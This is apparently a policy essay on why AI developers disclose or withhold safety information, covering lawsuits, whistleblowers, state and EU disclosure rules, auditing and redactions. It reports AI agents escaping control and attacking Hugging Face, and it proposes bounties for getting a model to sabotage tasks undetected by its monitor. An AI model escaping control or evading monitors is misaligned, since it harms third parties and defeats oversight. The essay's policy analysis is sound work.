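| HAWK | Yes, by running the attack | Yes, in reputation and publications | The designers and NIST |

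The Gujarat trial, in which auditors earned more for accurate readings and the regulator could shut a factory, also had all of these features. The Nimrod case had only the last, the power to ground the aircraft, which is useless if nobody has a reason to look for the fault. Each row is a single case, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Measurable outcomes may also just make it easier to notice when openness has worked.

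Some AI safeguards already fit the pattern. If a company claims that its filters stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon, an outsider who gets past them has shown that the claim is false. The company can pay a bounty for the finding and fix the filter or withdraw the model. Claims that a model has no hidden goals fit much less well. A single result may not settle whether such a claim is true, and METR, an outside evaluator, can't stop Anthropic from using a model even if it finds something alarming.

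AI developers could follow the example of HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version of the HAWK signature scheme that its designers published for people to attack. A developer could release a small model with a simplified copy of its monitoring system, and offer a prize to anyone who gets the model to sabotage a task without the monitor detecting it. A successful attack wouldn't prove that the full system was unsafe, since that system might have better safeguards. But the release would give outsiders something to test, and might reveal a weakness while there was still time to fix it.

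## What rewards and punishes disclosure

A developer that describes its safety problems frankly gives rivals, critics, regulators and lawyers material to use against it, while vague descriptions usually have no consequences. Companies rarely explain why they left something out, so the best evidence about their incentives comes from court papers, disclosure rules and people who used to write the disclosures.

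### Safety statements in court

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses two of OpenAI's statements against the company.

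OpenAI had told the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and with constant oversight, but the lawyers allege that in the preceding weeks it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI also admitted that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, which the lawyers cite as evidence of "alarming gaps" in its monitoring.

These are allegations, and OpenAI may have good answers to them. But punishing the two statements would create very different incentives. If a company is punished for falsely reassuring the public, its future reassurances become more believable, but if it is punished for admitting how it found out about an incident, it will probably admit less next time. Silence would not have helped OpenAI much here, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack. A company is much more tempted to say nothing when no outsider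 has noticed an incident.

Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that California accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point about the number of incidents, since a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more of them than a company that doesn't.

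The search is also expensive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity at more than $500,000 a day. By then OpenAI had notified the operators of six Australian government websites. Each discovery helps the people affected but may also help someone suing OpenAI. This is close to Polinsky and Shavell's worry that firms will avoid learning of dangers they would have to disclose, although OpenAI did search.

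Other authorities are comparing what companies promised with what they did. Florida sued OpenAI in June. Eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The same month, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

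A company's lawyers can respond to all this by making its statements more accurate or by making them harder to disprove. A developer describing its test environment, for example, could write that two employees watch every run and can cut the network connection within a minute, or that it tests models "in a controlled environment with appropriate oversight". The precise version would be much more useful to an outside expert, but it would also be easier to disprove, because one badly staffed night would make it false.

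### Testimony from the person who ran the reports

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In October 2026 he announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned because the company's culture was "broken".

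Robinson's account is the best public evidence about time pressure. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" from launch to launch that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes, let alone make them. Even if his 12 launches were spread evenly over his whole time at OpenAI, they would have come every three and a half months. A team on that schedule can finish each report but may never have time to ask whether the reports examine the right things.

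He also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with layers of backup and slow planning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, so he blames the pace and the culture rather than dishonest staff.

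OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Pusateri added that the company was tightening security in its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The reply has some support, since Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But a company can shelve a launch over a bad result and still give the people who write its reports too little time to think.

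This is one former employee's view, and he had hired a public relations firm before publishing it. But few people know more about how OpenAI produced its safety reports, and he was partly criticising work he had run himself. The news coverage of his essay doesn't mention any false statement in those reports. His complaint is about how carefully they were produced, which a reader of the finished documents would have trouble judging.

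Current employees have more to lose by speaking up. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals have no known connection to Robinson. If the researchers leaked trade secrets, many employers would have dismissed them too. But colleagues who don't know the details could easily conclude that it is safer to say nothing to outsiders, even about safety.

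Companies most openly justify withholding information by saying they need to protect secrets from rivals. Anthropic gave this reason when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But the evaluators best placed to notice that a company has withheld too much could lose future access if they complain.

### What a developer gains from openness

There is little evidence that large buyers refuse to sign contracts until they see the safety case, though their ability to do so should make customers the strongest commercial force for disclosure. In the closest experiment, Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to models on Hugging Face, and downloads rose in only one of two batches.

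Investors may have more influence on disclosure. Anthropic's securities filing in November gave a stronger warning about the speed of its research than its public risk report had in August. Its models had improved in between, which may explain some of the difference. But companies that sell shares can get into legal trouble for leaving out an important risk, so their lawyers have a reason to add warnings. Lawyers who check a safety report for secrets and embarrassing sentences mostly have reasons to cut material. However, companies tend to list every conceivable risk in securities filings, so readers learn to skim the warnings.

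The evidence that openness attracts recruits is weaker still. Robinson and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left publicly over safety, and experienced safety staff are hard to replace. But both men objected to how much risk the companies were taking, so neither departure shows that researchers choose employers for their openness.

Reputation seems to make companies want to avoid looking unusually secretive, but not to be unusually open. Wan and colleagues suspected this from the big developers' middling scores on the transparency index. A middling position has advantages because the most open company gives critics the most to quote, while the most secretive one attracts attention for its silence.

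### Four sets of rules

Rules can change these incentives by making silence costly. Four apply, or soon will, to most of the leading American developers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of any material change, according to the National Law Review. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

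SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. A rule tied only to public releases would have missed Anthropic's Model 2, for example. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the National Law Review explains. The public doesn't get these summaries.

SB 53 doesn't require independent audits. An earlier version would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also raised the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

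As amended, New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

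Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories send their full safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this helps to assess or reduce serious risks. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

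The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest and loosest of the four. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026, promising internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company later agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

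| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Safety framework, report on each new frontier model | Much the same as in California | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk | A roadmap for safety controls |
| What only the government gets | Incident reports, quarterly summaries on internal use | Incident reports | Full framework, model reports, incident reports | Nothing in the dated commitments |
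| Who checks | The attorney general, after the fact | A new state office | The AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | An auditor the company hires |
| What companies may withhold | Trade secrets and security details, with a reason | Much the same as in California | Sensitive details from the public, but very little from the AI Office | No rule in the dated commitments |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act, whichever is higher | None |
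| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August | Auditors due by 31 December |

The Accord's deadlines would be easy to meet without anyone outside learning much. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, and Stan notes that there is no date by which the auditor must finish. The dated commitments also don't specify what auditors can see or whether anyone will publish their findings. Companies have to hire auditors a month before they need standards for those auditors to check. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force.

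Although the Accord is voluntary, it may already have some legal force. If a company publishes a roadmap and then ignores it, the FTC or a state could argue that it deceived its customers. This would discourage companies from breaking promises, but it would also discourage them from making promises that are hard to keep.

### Substance or minimal compliance

Disclosure laws have made it harder for a company to publish nothing. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a late report like the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably be illegal now. A developer could perhaps still argue, as OpenAI did about GPT-4.1, that its model was not a frontier model.

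There is less sign that the laws have improved what companies write. The first major dispute under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied breaking them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, writes that a violation could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. California does not appear to have fined the company.

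Holding companies to their own frameworks gives them an incentive to make vague commitments. Suppose one developer promises to pause training if a model sabotages more than one in 1,000 test tasks, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both find a rate of one in 500 and continue training, only the first has clearly broken SB 53. Stelling and colleagues had already found phrases like "may consider" throughout the frameworks that companies published before the law took effect, and the law gives companies another reason to keep using them.

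California could fix some of this when it decides how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices the state still has to make. For example, the state could require each framework to include at least one measurable condition under which the company would stop. Companies would then compete to find a condition they were unlikely to meet, but outsiders could at least see and criticise the one they chose.

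The deadline for reporting incidents has a similar flaw. It runs from the day the company discovers the incident, so a company with excellent monitoring would face more deadlines than one with poor monitoring. If OpenAI's account is right, the company didn't know about the Hugging Face attack until days after it began, and had nothing to report until then. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking companies how they discovered each incident and treating late discovery as a failing in itself.

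California's fines are small for companies of this size and would matter mainly for the embarrassment and the precedent. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large, and about what OpenAI was spending every two days on its search for rogue agent activity. The European maximum for a company with revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, which could change the company's plans.

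When California sued OpenAI, it relied prominently on much older law. The first page of the complaint cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, and Attorney General Bonta is seeking penalties and a court order against OpenAI's risky activities. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) documents the subpoena, which the state served on 29 September, seven weeks before it sued. A subpoena can reach records that no published framework would contain. But this one came more than two months after the attack, whereas regular reporting is supposed to warn people beforehand.

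The European rules are hard to judge from outside because companies send their most detailed reports to the AI Office. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all signed the Code by the time of the 2025 transparency index and still scored in the middle, but the index covers only public disclosures. The companies may have told the AI Office much more, in which case outside experts who don't work for the Commission have learned little from those reports.

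Better evidence about SB 53 should start to arrive in 2027. From 1 January, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must produce one too, according to ZwillGen. The incident report will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them. This protects companies that report honestly, but it also prevents customers from rewarding the safer ones.

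Singer and colleagues defend the law as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to stricter rules. On this view, California trusts companies to design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. That is sensible for a technology that changes this quickly. So far verification has been the weaker part, and Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

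### Auditors the company doesn't choose

The Accord lets each company hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial there. A regulator or an independent body could choose the auditors instead and pay them from a common fund.

The main difficulty is finding enough outside experts. METR has about 35 employees and has placed six at Anthropic. Teams of that size at all six companies in the Accord would require 36 people, slightly more than METR's entire staff. Large consulting firms could supply enough people, but their staff may not know how an AI model can mislead a tester.

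Experts also move between the companies and the organisations that study them. The report by Singer and colleagues had 18 writers and advisers. By the time it came out, one was working at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not improper, but whoever chooses the auditors will struggle to find qualified people with no ties to the industry.

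Whoever chooses the auditor also gains power. A government could pick a lenient auditor for a company it likes and a hostile one for a company it dislikes. As a compromise, a company could propose several qualified auditors and an independent panel could pick one, on a multi-year contract that couldn't be ended over a critical report. Auditors would then have less reason to please the company, although working closely with it for several years might make them more sympathetic to it.

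### A duty to explain redactions

SB 53 already requires a developer that removes something from a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the original for five years. This takes little effort, and investigators can request the original later. But a company can usually justify a removal by writing "commercially sensitive", which gives readers almost no idea whether the missing passage matters.

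It would help more if someone outside the company stated whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusion. METR had the right to do this in its assessment of Anthropic's research speed. But a statement like "the redacted evidence makes the risk look higher" also reveals information, and companies might respond by showing evaluators less.

A redaction rule can also miss the most important omissions. Anthropic's public August report left out how close its research speed-up was to a factor of 2, but it contained no blacked-out text there because the company had written a less informative sentence for the public. A better rule would require a company to tell readers whenever its public report expresses more confidence than its internal one. Staff might then write the internal version with the public in mind, which would make it less useful to the executives who rely on it.

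### Full evidence for the government only

A company could give a regulator everything and the public a summary, which is roughly the arrangement in the EU's Code. Rivals would learn little. Officials could compare companies, which METR avoided doing in its Frontier Risk Report, and a government can also order a company to stop.

But the public would have to trust officials as well as companies. A small office may lack the expertise to understand what it receives, and a ministry accepted an obviously unfinished safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. Governments also have their own interests. They buy AI systems, want their own country's companies to win, and could be tempted to keep quiet about a danger in a model that their armed forces use.

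Even confidential reports might not be frank. In California, one state agency receives the incident reports and another has just sued OpenAI. A company that expects its confidential report to reach the attorney general will probably have its lawyers edit it as carefully as a public one.

### Protection for candid reporting

Under SB 53, developers can't retaliate against employees who report certain risks or violations, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. According to ZwillGen, developers also can't use policies to stop covered employees from disclosing a danger they have reasonable cause to believe exists. Employees still have to judge whether their concerns qualify, and many of Robinson's complaints, such as staff being too busy to think, might not qualify.

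Aviation protects people who honestly report mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers and removed their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't punish a pilot for an accidental violation reported to NASA within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. As a result, regulators learn about near misses that nobody would otherwise have mentioned.

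A similar rule for AI companies would need tight limits because a company's risky conduct, unlike a tired pilot's misreading of an altitude, may be deliberate. If reporting brought full immunity, a developer could report every escape by its agents and keep running the same tests. A narrower rule could stop regulators from using an incident report as evidence if the company filed it promptly and in full, but still let them prove the same conduct in other ways. It shouldn't prevent victims from suing or cover incidents that outsiders had already discovered.

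If such a rule had covered an attack that OpenAI discovered and reported itself, California's lawyers could not have quoted the company's report of what went wrong, but they could still have quoted its earlier assurance that its experiments were under constant oversight. The state would sometimes lose a case that it could have won by quoting a company's report, but companies would have less reason to leave damaging details out of their reports.
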